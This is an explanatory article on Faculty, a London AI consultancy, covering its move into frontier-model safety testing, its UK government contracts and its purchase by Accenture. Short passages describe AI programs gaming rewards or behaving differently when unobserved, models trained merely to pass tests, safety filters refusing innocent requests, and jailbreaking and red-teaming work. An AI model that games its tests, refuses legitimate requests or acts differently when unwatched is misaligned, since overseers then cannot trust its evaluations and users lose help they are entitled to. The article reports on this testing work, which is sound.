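# Faculty's shift from data science consulting to AI safety

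## What kind of company was Faculty before it tested frontier AI models?

Faculty is a London company that builds artificial intelligence for governments and businesses. Three friends founded it in 2014 as a training scheme for scientists who wanted jobs in data science, and it grew into a consultancy whose clients ranged from supermarkets to the National Health Service. In September 2023 the UK government hired it to research AI safety, and AI companies later hired it to test their most advanced models. The consulting firm Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty in March 2026. Six months later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, chose Faculty to lead its first announced partnership for evaluation from inside the company.

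Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists Faculty's tasks as evaluating and red-teaming frontier models, conducting alignment assessments and testing safeguards. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its protections hold. Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as someone who wants to misuse or break it. An alignment assessment tests whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend, including when it may be unobserved. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The British government has its own testing body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which grew out of the 2023 Frontier AI Taskforce and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

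From 2014 to 2022 Faculty's trade was something else: applied AI, which means building or adapting AI for a client's own task.

### A fellowship that became a consultancy

The founders were Marc Warner, a physicist with a research fellowship at Harvard; Angie Ma, who also had a doctorate in physics; and Andrew Brookes, a software engineer and a school friend of Warner's. Warner told Williams, in *Without Marc Warner "thousands would be dead"* (2021), that he first took an interest in AI "through the kind of AI safety angle", by reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom. But the idea for the company came from American programmes that turned academics into commercial data scientists. Warner thought he would set one up in Britain while he considered the bigger questions. He said he stayed because he felt loyal to his friends.

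They called it Advanced Skills Initiative, and later ASI Data Science. Its fellowship placed people with new doctorates on secondment with client companies, and the firm could then hire the ones it liked best. This gave the consultancy a very good way to recruit. By 2021, Williams reported, between 5 and 10 per cent of Britain's doctoral students in maths, physics and engineering applied each year, and one applicant in ten got in. Faculty says the fellowship has 425 alumni.

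The company took its new name in February 2019. Faculty's announcement, *hello world* (2019), described the business as the fellowship, strategy advice and training, a software platform for data scientists, and "a thriving research programme on AI Safety". Digital Marketplace's *Faculty Frontier*, an entry in the government's catalogue of suppliers, describes a later software product that forecasts demand, simulates an organisation's operations and lets managers try out decisions before making them. Despite its name, the product is unrelated to frontier models. Accenture (2026) has since added it to its own range.

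Much of Faculty's consulting was unglamorous work, such as helping clients post fewer flyers to people who would never buy anything and helping airlines throw away fewer sandwiches. Warner said in 2020 that about 80 per cent of the business came from the private sector. In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Evening Standard's *Data driven* named Tesco, Centrica, Network Rail and John Lewis among the clients and quoted Warner as saying that AI "isn't scary robot stuff".

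Faculty raised outside money in two main rounds. In 2016 it raised £1.5 million from backers including the venture investor Robin Klein and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who later took part in a war game that Faculty ran on the risks of advanced AI. In 2021 it raised £30 million from the Apax Digital Fund.

### Two government projects, and some awkward friends

In February 2018 the Home Office announced a tool, built by ASI, for detecting propaganda videos from Daesh (Islamic State). It cost £600,000 of public money, according to Business Insider's *The UK government has developed AI so powerful it can block 99.99%*. ASI trained the model on more than 1,000 Daesh videos, and the Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* (2018) reported that it detected 94% of propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy".

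That phrase combines two numbers, which ASI reported separately three days later in *Flagging extremist content online* (2018). The model gives each video a probability of being extremist, and the user picks a threshold above which to flag it. A higher threshold flags fewer innocent videos but misses more propaganda. At the threshold ASI chose, the model caught 94% of the extremist videos and correctly left 99.995% of the others unflagged. On a site with 5 million uploads a day, that would mean about 250 false alarms a day, few enough for one analyst to check.

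The figures are impressive, but they come from a test of about 100,000 files, so the false-alarm rate is based on five mistakes or fewer. Even at that rate, most flags could still be wrong. If 100 of those 5 million uploads were propaganda, the tool would catch 94 of them and raise 250 false alarms. The test also used fixed files, and propagandists can re-edit a video to avoid detection. Wired reported in the week of the launch that Daesh could easily evade the tool, and the Financial Times found a year later that no company had adopted it, even though it was free.

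The pandemic project was used far more. Faculty built the NHS Covid-19 Early Warning System, which forecast hospital admissions and the need for life-saving equipment up to three weeks ahead (techUK, *COVID-19 Early Warning System*, 2022). It combined case numbers, calls to the 111 helpline and data from Apple and Google on people's movements. Faculty (2021) says it used Bayesian hierarchical modelling, in which the estimate for one hospital trust depends partly on the pattern across other trusts. This makes the forecast more stable where local numbers are small. In *Forecasting hospital demand and capacity at the height of the pandemic*, Faculty claims that the system had more than 1,000 users and predicted admissions "112%" better than a simpler model, but it doesn't name the simpler model or the measure of error. Warner says there that the system had to be "explainable" because senior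 officials had to rely on it. Williams thought Warner's most important contribution was arguably his personal criticism of the government's herd immunity plan rather than any of the company's modelling.

Warner could make that criticism because he knew Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser. Cummings had hired Faculty in 2016 to build models for Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. Vote Leave paid the company £114,000. Cummings's private consultancy later paid it almost £260,000 over two years, and neither side would explain why, according to The Week's *Vote Leave's AI firm handed government contracts worth £3m*. The New European (2020) reported that Lord Agnew, a minister who oversaw the Government Digital Service, owned £90,000 of shares in Faculty. Agnew moved them into a blind trust that September, and the National Audit Office found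 no evidence that ministers had taken part in procurement decisions. Warner denied any favouritism and told Williams that the company had worked with government long before Boris Johnson took office. Faculty says it gave up political work in 2019.

### What "safe" meant

In an undated essay, *Safety from the start*, Faculty explained why a consultancy had a safety research group. Its author had read Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent machines. The essay takes those dangers seriously but notes that many experts think they are decades away. It argues by analogy that an asteroid due in a few decades would still be a reason to start work now. Faculty decided to begin with concrete short-term problems and work up to the "more esoteric" ones, and expected some commercial return after about five years.

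The return came sooner because clients already had the short-term problems. Faculty divided these into fairness, robustness (a model keeps working in messy real conditions), privacy and explainability. A bank or a hospital wants all four, at the very least to avoid lawsuits. In public, Faculty used the term "AI safety" for these problems. For example, when AI News (2019) interviewed Ilya Feige, Faculty's head of research, he had just given a talk on fairness subtitled "Latest developments in AI safety".

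*Parenting* (Frye and Feige, 2019), an early paper from Faculty's London office, is closer to today's worries. It dealt with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Such a program may find an unintended way to earn them, cause damage on the way to its goal, or behave differently when its supervisor is absent. Frye and Feige had their program pause in unfamiliar surroundings until a human chose between two possible actions. At other times it recorded clips of its behaviour, and the human picked the better of a pair. The clips grew longer as training went on, so that a person who could not see why a move was good could see where it led. The method worked in small grid puzzles that other researchers had designed to capture these problems. In these tests, a computer program that gave perfect answers stood in for the human, and Frye and Feige said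 that later tests should not assume perfect answers.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Faculty's explainability papers were closer to its consulting work. They build on a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. When the rule is used to explain a model, the inputs are the team members and the prediction is the earnings.

Take an invented model that estimates the chance that someone earns more than $50,000, using only sex and occupation. The average prediction over everybody is 24%. For one man, a manager, it is 54%, so there are 30 percentage points to divide. Suppose that someone who knew only his sex would expect a prediction of 34%, and someone who knew only his occupation would expect 50%. The credit each input earns then depends on which comes first:

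| Order | Credit to sex | Credit to occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Sex first | 34 − 24 = 10 | 54 − 34 = 20 |
| Occupation first | 54 − 50 = 4 | 50 − 24 = 26 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7 | 23 |

The procedure is the same with more inputs, but three inputs have six orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so software usually samples the orders.

Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total; an input that never changes the result gets nothing; the shares for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their shares; and two inputs that carry identical information get equal shares. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) drops the last condition to account for causation. Frye and Feige were at Faculty, and Colin Rowat was at the University of Birmingham. A person's sex can influence their occupation but not the reverse,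 and an average over both orders ignores this. The asymmetric version lets the analyst give some orders more weight than others. With all the weight on "sex first", the manager's 30 points divide into 10 and 20, and sex gets credit for any effect it has through occupation. With all the weight on "occupation first", sex gets 4, which is its effect once occupation is known.

The second choice can be used to test for discrimination. Frye, Rowat and Feige made up two sets of college admissions data in which men won places far more often than women. In one, the gap arose only because women mostly applied to the more competitive department. In the other, men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record. With department placed first, gender's share was zero in the fair set and clearly above zero in the unfair one. Ordinary Shapley values did not distinguish the two sets. On real census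 data, sex went from a minor factor to the largest when age, sex, race and native country were placed ahead of the other inputs.

Someone using the method has to decide what causes what, and whether choice of department is a fair reason for the gap. Frye, Rowat and Feige warned that wrong causal assumptions would cancel the benefit, and that regulators should not approve an algorithm just because it comes with an explanation.

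A companion paper gave them good grounds for the warning. The usual software estimates what a model would predict from sex alone by filling in the other inputs at random, which produces impossible people, such as a husband who has never married. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), all six of them at Faculty, retrained an income model with a penalty for relying on sex. The new model made the same predictions as the old one in 98.5% of cases, yet the usual method now gave sex a share of zero. The model could get the same information from inputs correlated with sex. When the team used only realistic combinations of inputs, sex had a similar share in both models.

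This was solid research, and other people use it. The R and Python software documented in *shapr* (2025) includes asymmetric Shapley values.

### From a client's model to someone else's

In all this work, each model had a single task, and its owner wanted to know why it gave the answers it did. A frontier model can be used for many tasks, and the tester, who did not build it, wants to know how people could misuse it. Faculty's *OpenAI*, a chapter from a company book, describes the newer work, in which experts question a model about dangerous subjects and randomised trials compare what people can achieve with and without the model's help. Faculty has also tested ways to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

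Much of this experience carries over to testing frontier models. People with doctorates in physics or statistics can learn to run randomised trials well, because these are ordinary experimental science. One common safeguard is a second model that checks each answer before the user sees it. Whoever sets its threshold faces the same trade-off as with the Daesh detector, except that the mistakes are innocent requests refused rather than innocent videos flagged. The retrained income model is also a useful lesson, since a developer can train a model until it passes a test while barely changing its behaviour.

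Shapley values are poorly suited to testing frontier models. They require a fixed list of inputs and a number to divide among them. A tester can compute a share for each word of a prompt, but can't use those shares to judge whether the model could help somebody make a weapon. That takes biologists, chemists and security specialists who can recognise a dangerous answer, and people skilled at getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Faculty's earlier projects required little of either kind of expertise. *Safety from the start* had predicted that explainability and robustness tools would extend to "much more complex algorithms". That prediction looks about half right so far, since the chapter on OpenAI covers stress-testing models at length but doesn't mention Shapley values.

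Mistakes are also harder to detect in red teaming than in forecasting. Faculty could check its forecasts of hospital admissions against the actual numbers within three weeks. A red team that fails to get dangerous help from a model cannot tell from the failure alone whether the model is unable to give it or the team asked in the wrong way.

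## How did Faculty come to test frontier AI models, and what reasons did it give?

Faculty's first announced deal with a frontier AI company was to help customers use that company's products. On 13 March 2023, three and a half months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI made Faculty its first integration partner and its only partner in Europe. Faculty (2023) described the job as evaluating OpenAI's models and adapting them for clients. Faculty had already used one of the models to write synthetic doctors' notes for NHS England, to study privacy risks in the health service's free-text records. Elastik, an education company, wanted help marking pupils' writing, and WebMD wanted summaries of medical information for its editors.

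This was applied AI work with OpenAI as a new supplier. In the announcement, "evaluate" meant checking whether a model did a client's job well enough and without bias or harmful use. The announcement didn't mention testing OpenAI's models before their release. But less than six months later, the British government hired Faculty for AI safety research, and three more contracts followed by the end of 2024.

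| Date | Subject | Value | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2023 | AI safety research for the Taskforce | £487,325 | Direct award |
| January 2024 | Four research topics for AISI | £1,054,475 | Direct award |
| 16 October 2024 | Survey of attacks and safeguards for AISI | £298,630 | Order through a list of approved suppliers |
| 20 December 2024 | Redacted | Redacted | Order through a list of approved suppliers |

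### "A unique capability"

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed first the Taskforce and then AISI, bought the work each time. Find Tender's *AI Safety Research Services* reproduces DSIT's one-line description of the September 2023 work: "Link to a unique capability Faculty have." DSIT didn't explain the capability. The work ended on 3 November, the day after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the notice on Contracts Finder (2023) links to the summit's web page, so the Taskforce probably wanted results in time for the summit.

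This was a direct award, a public contract given to one supplier without a competition. DSIT justified this by saying that competition was "absent for technical reasons" and that only Faculty could supply the services. It gave price as the award criterion, which is hard to apply to a single bid.

The second contract was worth more than twice as much, for three months' work. Contracts Finder (2024) lists its topics as "Multi modal models, Jailbreaking pipeline, Bio data obfuscation and Spear-phishing". A multimodal model handles images or sound as well as text. A jailbreak is a way to make a model answer a request that its safeguards should block, and a jailbreaking pipeline presumably generates and tries many automatically. Spear-phishing is fraud that uses a message tailored to one victim. "Bio data obfuscation" is harder to interpret, but it may mean disguising or removing hazardous biology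 in a model's training data, which would fit Faculty's work on making models unlearn dangerous knowledge.

The paperwork looks hurried. Contracts Finder gives the award date as 1 January, a public holiday, while Find a Tender (2024) gives 16 January, five days after the work began. The two notices also differ on whether Faculty is a small business.

DSIT again wrote that only Faculty could supply the services, but it wrote the same about other suppliers. Two days later it used the same sentence, with the name changed, to justify giving FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, £235,084 of work on biology tests (Find a Tender, 2024). In March 2024 it used the sentence again for Turing Innovations, the commercial arm of the Alan Turing Institute. Find a Tender's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* records that contract at £160,750, and it sounds like the sort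 of work Faculty does.

So the sentence is standard legal wording and weak evidence that Faculty had no rivals. A new institute that needed to test models within weeks had an obvious reason to avoid a long tender. Faculty was also an easy choice, since it had worked for government for years and employed many scientists.

### One survey, two notices, and a redacted order

In November 2024 DSIT published two notices for the same contract, each recording a payment of £298,630 to Faculty. Contracts Finder (2024) marks the first notice as replaced on the day it appeared. The second (Contracts Finder, 2024) has the same tender number, award date, start date and end date, but DSIT had rewritten the description and raised the top of the price range from £600,000 to £900,000.

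AISI wanted Faculty to map the attack surfaces, attack vectors and safeguards of certain closed-source AI systems, whose developers keep the model's inner workings private. An attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can reach a system, such as a chat window or a file upload, and an attack vector is a particular route in. AISI would add Faculty's map to its threat models, which describe how somebody might get past a system's defences and use the model for crime.

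DSIT bought this survey through a dynamic purchasing system, a list of approved suppliers from which a department can buy directly or invite bids. It probably invited bids, since the AI Safety Institute's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024) holds Faculty to commitments made in its tender. The form also names two subcontractors, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa. A separate schedule covers the deliverables. The form adds no special terms on who owns the results, so the government's standard terms apply.

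The survey cost about £15,000 a week, compared with about £81,000 a week for the four research topics. The survey may simply have had fewer people working on it.

A second order form, dated 20 December 2024, appears to be a fourth contract. It ran for three months with an option for three more, whereas the survey ran for almost five, and it had no subcontractors. DSIT redacted the subject and value, but DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024) still shows some terms. Faculty had to report to AISI and meet with it every week. Faculty also paid for computing up to a limit, after which the government would reimburse it, so the work probably involved running models rather than just writing about them.

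AISI owns whatever Faculty develops under the contract. Faculty gets a permanent licence to reuse it, but must tell AISI first, and AISI can refuse if it has a reasonable justification. Faculty could therefore use a method it had developed with public money in its work for an AI company, if AISI agreed. AISI would sometimes have good grounds to refuse, since a developer that has a test can train its model to pass it.

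Other organisations have won the AISI work advertised since then. Deloitte won a £950,000 contract for chemistry tests in February 2025 against two other bidders. In July 2025 Rethink Priorities, a research group, won up to £5 million of work on cyber-attacks and autonomous AI, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). DSIT received 18 bids and based 70% of the score on quality. It didn't name the losing bidders, so Faculty may have been one of them. RAND Europe won a smaller contract, on AI risks to critical infrastructure, in December 2025 (Contracts Finder (2026)). Two years earlier, DSIT had written that only one company could do the work it needed.

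The list of Faculty's contracts may be missing later ones, because DSIT can take almost a year to publish an award. In October 2025 it published a £2.3 million award to Smarter Society that it had made almost a year earlier (Contracts Finder, 2025). The award was for running a fund that pays outsiders to write evaluations.

### From a threat to a score

DSIT's notices don't describe Faculty's tests, but AISI and its other suppliers have explained how this kind of testing works. A tester starts by identifying who might misuse the model, what for, and what holds them back today. In spear-phishing, for example, a fraudster's main difficulty may be the time it takes to research each victim. A useful test would then measure whether the model cuts that time or makes the messages more convincing. Testing only whether the model can write a plausible email would be pointless, because it clearly can.

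Somebody then has to write the tasks and decide what counts as a good answer. Deloitte's contract, in Find Tender's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), lists the parts: questions or tasks, rubrics for grading them, baseline scores from human experts, and experts to grade the model's answers. The baseline is essential because a model that scores 60% is doing better than experts who score 40% but much worse than experts who score 90%.

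*Our First Year*, by AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, described three ways to run the test. Automated benchmarks use hundreds of questions to gauge a model's abilities quickly. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work through scenarios with the model at length. Human uplift studies measure how much people gain from having the model's help, and resemble the randomised trials that Faculty describes in its chapter on OpenAI.

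Anthropic published a clear example of an uplift study in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that reports its tests of the model. Deloitte, not Faculty, designed this trial, in which PhD-level scientists had to write out a difficult virology procedure. Those with the model scored 0.668 on average, 1.97 times the average for those with only the internet. Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important warning sign. The result was so close to that threshold that falling below it offers little reassurance. However, as Anthropic also pointed out, a good written procedure may not lead to success in a laboratory.

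Automated tests are easy to repeat but narrow. Expert graders can judge complicated answers, but they may disagree. Anthropic considered one set of 33 questions on biological weapons unreliable because people had graded the answers. Uplift studies come closest to measuring the real concern, but they are slow; participants in the Opus 4.5 study had four days for their task.

The client gets a report at the end, and often very little of it is made public. Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI couldn't release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. They also stressed that AISI's tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model.

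### Biology tests for Anthropic, red-teaming for OpenAI

The best public account of Faculty's testing for an AI company is in Anthropic's system cards. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports on six biology tests that Anthropic developed with Faculty. The model had to complete multi-step analysis and design tasks related to pathogens. It had access to specialist software, such as programs that predict how a protein folds, and had to search large biological databases and fix its own mistakes. The grading allowed partial credit, so a model could earn points for a sensible approach that didn't quite work.

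Outside partners helped choose a lower and an upper threshold for each test. Anthropic treats a score below the lower threshold as evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested. A score above it means that this test can no longer rule out the danger, but doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Anthropic staff and Faculty specialists also read many of the transcripts to see how the model had reached its answers.

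On four of the six tests, all the models scored clearly below the lower threshold. On another, half of the outputs from the two new models scored above it, and on the last, a substantial number did. Anthropic concluded that both new models were still a long way from speeding up this kind of research.

The transcripts also showed that in some of the tests a model could get a very high score by finding the answer in published papers or remembering it from training. The tests were supposed to measure whether a model could analyse a new pathogen, so answers found or remembered this way inflate the scores. That makes low results more reassuring and high ones harder to interpret. Anthropic said it expected to fix the problem.

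Six months later Claude Opus 4.5 crossed the lower threshold on three of the six tests, and Anthropic noted that earlier models had already crossed the same three. Four results were clearly below the threshold in the May card, so either a model released in between had crossed another one or Anthropic had changed how it counted. Anthropic repeated its description of the tests almost word for word and didn't say whether it had fixed the leakage. AI companies have released much more capable models since, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

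Faculty's role here was mostly to supply biology tests. Anthropic ran them and decided what the scores meant. Deloitte and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, provided other biology tests. In both cards, a separate section on third-party assessments names only the British and American government institutes.

Much less is public about Faculty's results for OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thanked Faculty for its "efforts contributing to red teaming" in a quotation on Faculty's home page, but he didn't name a model or a finding. By December 2024, OpenAI reported outside red-teaming as a regular part of its safety work. Its *o1 system card* (2024) lists outside red-teaming alongside the company's own evaluations and tests under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Outsiders can see from Faculty's own chapter roughly what it does for OpenAI, but they have little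 evidence for judging the quality of that work.

### The reasons, and when Faculty gave them

Warner gave his main reason in the March 2023 announcement. He said AI would bring vast benefits, but "the risks are real", and companies should introduce it safely "both to capture the benefits, and to build trust". He was treating safety as a condition of using AI widely. That argument suits a company whose business is helping clients adopt AI, and it doesn't depend on any view about superintelligent machines.

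Faculty makes a similar case on its undated sales page, *AI Safety & Governance*, where it says "biased outputs" and "leaking sensitive data" threaten a client's reputation and profits. It also gives a public-spirited reason, arguing that safety is essential wherever a wrong decision affects society, and mentions its work for the police and the NHS. But it mostly offers to protect clients from dangers its researchers were working on in 2019, such as unfairness and loss of privacy. Its work on frontier models appears mainly as a credential. Clients that will never build a frontier model, such as banks, may still be impressed that OpenAI trusts Faculty to test one.

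Altman also endorses Faculty on that page, calling it a "natural and wonderful partner" that has cared about AI safety for a long time. He was a customer and a business partner, so his praise is weak as independent evidence. But the claim about Faculty's long interest does hold up. In 2021, when few companies could have paid Faculty to test a frontier model, Warner told Williams that AI safety had first drawn him to the field. *Parenting*, the 2019 paper on programs that learn by trial and error, dealt with problems that commercial clients such as supermarkets were unlikely to have.

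Faculty's concern with safety came before the paying customers, and its testing service came later. When Faculty announced its partnership with OpenAI in March 2023, it offered businesses safe deployment. The Taskforce hired it for safety research that September, and by the time Faculty wrote its sales page, it could already cite "leading labs and governments" as clients for frontier testing. In an early essay, Faculty had predicted roughly this order, with research first and a commercial return some years later.

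The same dates also fit a more ordinary explanation, that Faculty saw a business opportunity. It had many scientists available, good contacts in government and a new partnership with OpenAI, and a well-funded buyer needed help quickly. Both explanations are probably true. Evidence that Faculty had done frontier safety work at a loss, or turned down a profitable AI project because it was unsafe, would help show how much each mattered, but neither the 2023 announcement nor the sales page mentions such a case.

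## How large a part of Faculty's business is AI safety?

AI safety has probably brought in only a small part of Faculty's income. Government safety contracts made up about 5% of turnover in the highest year for which figures are known. AI companies' fees for testing are private and could raise the share considerably, but Faculty would have needed a very large safety team to make testing its main business. Accenture mostly talked about applied AI and software when it bought the company in 2026, but gave safety more weight after the agreement with Anthropic.

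### Growing fast and losing money

Endole's *Faculty Science Limited* summarises the company's accounts for the year to 31 March 2025 and gives the change from the year before, so subtraction gives the earlier figures. The last row of the table is the total of the known contracts from the Taskforce and AISI, counted in the year Faculty did the work.

| | Year to March 2024 | Year to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
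| Turnover | £32.35m | £41.73m |
| Employees | 306 | 372 |
| Cash | £17.04m | £11.95m |
| Net assets | £21.73m | £17.98m |
| Known government safety contracts | £1.54m | £0.30m, plus one redacted |

Turnover rose by 29% and staff by 22%. Faculty still lost £3.8 million before tax in the second year, according to Consultancy.uk's *Accenture swoops for UK start-up Faculty amid AI services pivot* (2026), or about 9p for every pound of turnover. Its cash fell by £5.1 million, and at that rate the rest would have lasted a little over two years. Losing money like this isn't unusual for a company spending investors' money on growth, but Faculty would eventually have had to make a profit or raise more money.

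The growth started well before this. When the sale was announced, Mark Beith, a partner at Faculty's investor Apax, said the company had quadrupled its revenues in four years (Apax, 2026). If those four years ended in March 2025, turnover was roughly £10 million in the year to March 2021.

Endole gives Faculty's turnover as a single figure, with no breakdown for safety or by sector. Apax lists safety among Faculty's services, alongside AI strategy and building AI systems, but gives no figure for any of them. Warner's estimate that 80 per cent of the business came from the private sector dates from 2020, before most of Faculty's growth.

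### An estimate from public contracts

The three government safety awards with a published value total £1,840,430. The first two were worth £1,541,800 together. Faculty did almost all of that work between September 2023 and March 2024, so they made up about 4.8% of turnover in that financial year. The third, for the survey of attacks and safeguards, made up 0.7% of turnover the following year.

If DSIT paid the same weekly rate for the redacted December 2024 order as for the four research topics, the order's first three months were worth about £1.05 million, and government safety work made up 3.2% of Faculty's turnover in the year to March 2025. At the survey's much lower weekly rate, the share would be 1.2%. Faculty may also have won later work that DSIT has not yet published.

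Faculty has won single contracts for other work that were as large as its AI safety awards. In 2020 it won £2.33 million of work for the NHSX AI Lab, part of the health service's digital programme, more than the three safety awards combined. A 2025 contract for AI work on the "reset" of Britain's relations with the European Union was worth £1.5 million, about as much as the first two safety awards.

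A contract's published value may overstate the income it brings in a year, because the contract may run for several years and the client may spend less than the published maximum. Dividing the safety awards by a year's turnover is reasonable only because the work was so brief. The same calculation for a large NHS contract could be badly misleading.

The bigger unknown is how much OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies pay Faculty. Headcount gives a rough idea of how large that sum could be. Faculty's turnover in the year to March 2025 was about £112,000 per employee. At that average, about 37 people working full time on safety would have brought in a tenth of turnover, or £4.2 million, and 186 would have brought in half. Specialist testers may well bring in more than the average employee, but even at twice the average, it would have taken 93 of them to bring in half of turnover.

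AI safety could easily have been a tenth of Faculty's business, but half is hard to believe, because one of Faculty's main investors was calling the company "the UK's standout applied AI business" nine months later.

Faculty's job advertisements from 2026 place safety in a unit called National Security and AI Safety, which combines work for AI companies with work for government. The combination makes commercial sense because an expert on cyber-attacks, for example, can be useful both to a security agency and to a company that wants to know whether its model could help an attacker. Even the unit's headcount would therefore be a poor measure of the testing business, since some of its staff may never work on a frontier model.

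The share also depends on what counts as AI safety. A bank that asks Faculty to check a lending model for bias is buying something Faculty called AI safety in 2019. Counting all such checks would make the share larger, perhaps much larger, but they are usually one step in a bigger project, and a client may not pay for them separately. The estimates here cover the testing and research that Faculty sells to governments and AI companies.

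### The price Accenture paid

Accenture agreed to buy Faculty on 6 January 2026. BusinessCloud (2026) reported that the two companies had worked together since December 2023 and that Warner would remain Faculty's chief executive while becoming Accenture's chief technology officer. He also joined Accenture's global management committee. More than 400 Faculty staff joined Accenture through the deal, which closed in the week before Accenture's results call of 19 March.

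The companies did not disclose terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026), but BusinessCloud put the deal at more than $1 billion. The figure seems to come from two of Faculty's investors, Apax Digital and Mercuri, who said the sale had made the company a "unicorn", a start-up worth over $1 billion. Consultancy.uk attributed the claim to them, citing the Financial Times. Beith sat on Faculty's board, so he was in a position to know the price, but he also had reason to favour a flattering figure.

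Accenture (2026) reported spending $2.8 billion on acquisitions, net of the cash acquired, in the nine months to the end of May. It described each one as "individually immaterial" and gave no separate price for Faculty. About $1.6 billion of investment, most of it on three acquisitions, fell in the quarter that ended in February, before the Faculty deal closed. That leaves roughly $1.2 billion for Faculty and everything else Accenture bought in the other six months, so Faculty could have cost more than $1 billion only if the other purchases were small.

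Accenture's goodwill figures leave less room for a high price. Goodwill is the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the assets an accountant can identify, and it is usually most of the price for a company whose main asset is its staff. Over the nine months, Accenture added $876 million of goodwill in its Europe, Middle East and Africa region, for all its purchases there. It may have assigned some of Faculty's goodwill to other regions, since it plans to sell Faculty's services worldwide. The investors may also have counted payments to staff who stay on, which accountants normally treat as pay rather than as part of the price. The accounts don't contradict the unicorn claim, but they fit a price of around $1 billion better than one far above it.

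Accenture paid $1 billion (£740 million) for Faculty, almost 18 times Faculty's turnover for the year to March 2025 and about $2.5 million per employee. That is a lot for a loss-making company, so Accenture must have been paying mainly for what it expected Faculty to become.

### People, software or safety?

On the March results call, Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, described Faculty as an "AI-native services company with a decision-intelligence product business". The product is Frontier, its software for trying out business decisions. Sweet said that Faculty would help Accenture serve unmet demand for AI "with non-FTE revenue" (*Second Quarter Fiscal 2026 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript*, Accenture, 2026). FTE stands for full-time equivalent, and non-FTE revenue is income that doesn't depend on how many people a firm bills for, such as software subscriptions. Investors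 tend to value software income more highly because a software company can double it without doubling its staff, while a consultancy has to hire roughly twice as many consultants to double its ordinary income.

Sweet did not mention safety in that description. She put Faculty under "AI-powered transformation", alongside two companies that Accenture had bought to expand its work with Palantir, the American data software company.

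Apax likewise said Faculty had changed from a services company into one with a software platform "at its core". It singled out drug companies and other life sciences clients as a source of growth. City AM's *Accenture bets on British AI talent with Faculty buy* cited Novartis, which uses the software to improve the economics of clinical trials, and named two data software companies, Palantir and Quantexa, as Faculty's competitors.

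In 2025, though, Faculty was probably still earning most of its money from its people's time rather than from software. On the same call, Sweet said that Ookla, an internet measurement company that Accenture was also buying, had 430 employees and $231 million of revenue from subscriptions and licences. That is about $537,000 per employee, compared with about $150,000 at Faculty. The gap doesn't mean that Frontier was failing, because a young product can need many engineers before it earns much.

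City AM wrote that the purchase was "even more about people than products", and Warner's promotion supports that. The number of people matters less than who they are, since Faculty's 400 staff added only about half of one per cent to the roughly 77,000 AI and data staff Accenture had when it agreed the deal.

From the start, AI safety was one of Accenture's stated reasons for buying Faculty. City AM's report on the January announcement lists applied AI, decision intelligence and AI safety as the skills Accenture would gain. Safety had become more prominent by the results call of 1 October, when Accenture said it had bought Faculty partly for its "deep safety experience", according to AlphaSense's summary of the call, *Accenture PLC Earnings*.

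Accenture made that remark less than two weeks after the Anthropic agreement, which Anthropic's *Partnerships* page dates to 18 September. A company would naturally stress the part of an old purchase that had just won it a famous client. Accenture had already given this reason in its January announcement, so it did not invent it afterwards, but Sweet left it out when she explained the purchase to shareholders in March, before the agreement.

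### After the Anthropic agreement

The October results give no useful information about income from evaluation. Accenture's financial year had ended on 31 August, before the agreement, so the results could not have included fees from it. Fairfield (2026) reported in *Accenture CEO* that Sweet named large client projects, partnerships with technology companies, and data and AI as the quarter's main drivers of growth.

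The first quarter that could include such fees ended on 30 November. Even then, they will be hard to see, because Accenture divides its revenue by region, by industry and into consulting and managed services, and any income from evaluation would be combined with other income in those totals. It forecast revenue of between $18.95 billion and $19.6 billion for the quarter. The $650 million range is more than ten times Faculty's turnover for the whole year to March 2025.

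Faculty's own accounts are a better source. The accounts for the year to March 2026 are due by the end of December, but that year ended almost six months before the Anthropic agreement. The following year's accounts would cover the agreement if Accenture keeps Faculty as a separate company with the same financial year and books the income there.

The evidence up to the sale suggests that Faculty added safety testing to its consulting work rather than switching from one to the other. Its turnover grew by £9.4 million in the year to March 2025, about five times the combined value of the three published safety awards. It kept winning ordinary government work, and it invested enough in Frontier that its investors described software as the company's big change.

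Accenture says it will invest $1 billion in safety over five years. That averages $200 million a year, more than three times Faculty's annual turnover before the sale. If much of the money goes into Faculty, more of its staff could soon work on safety than on consulting, even if clients don't pay enough to cover the cost.

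## Can Faculty independently judge companies that pay it?

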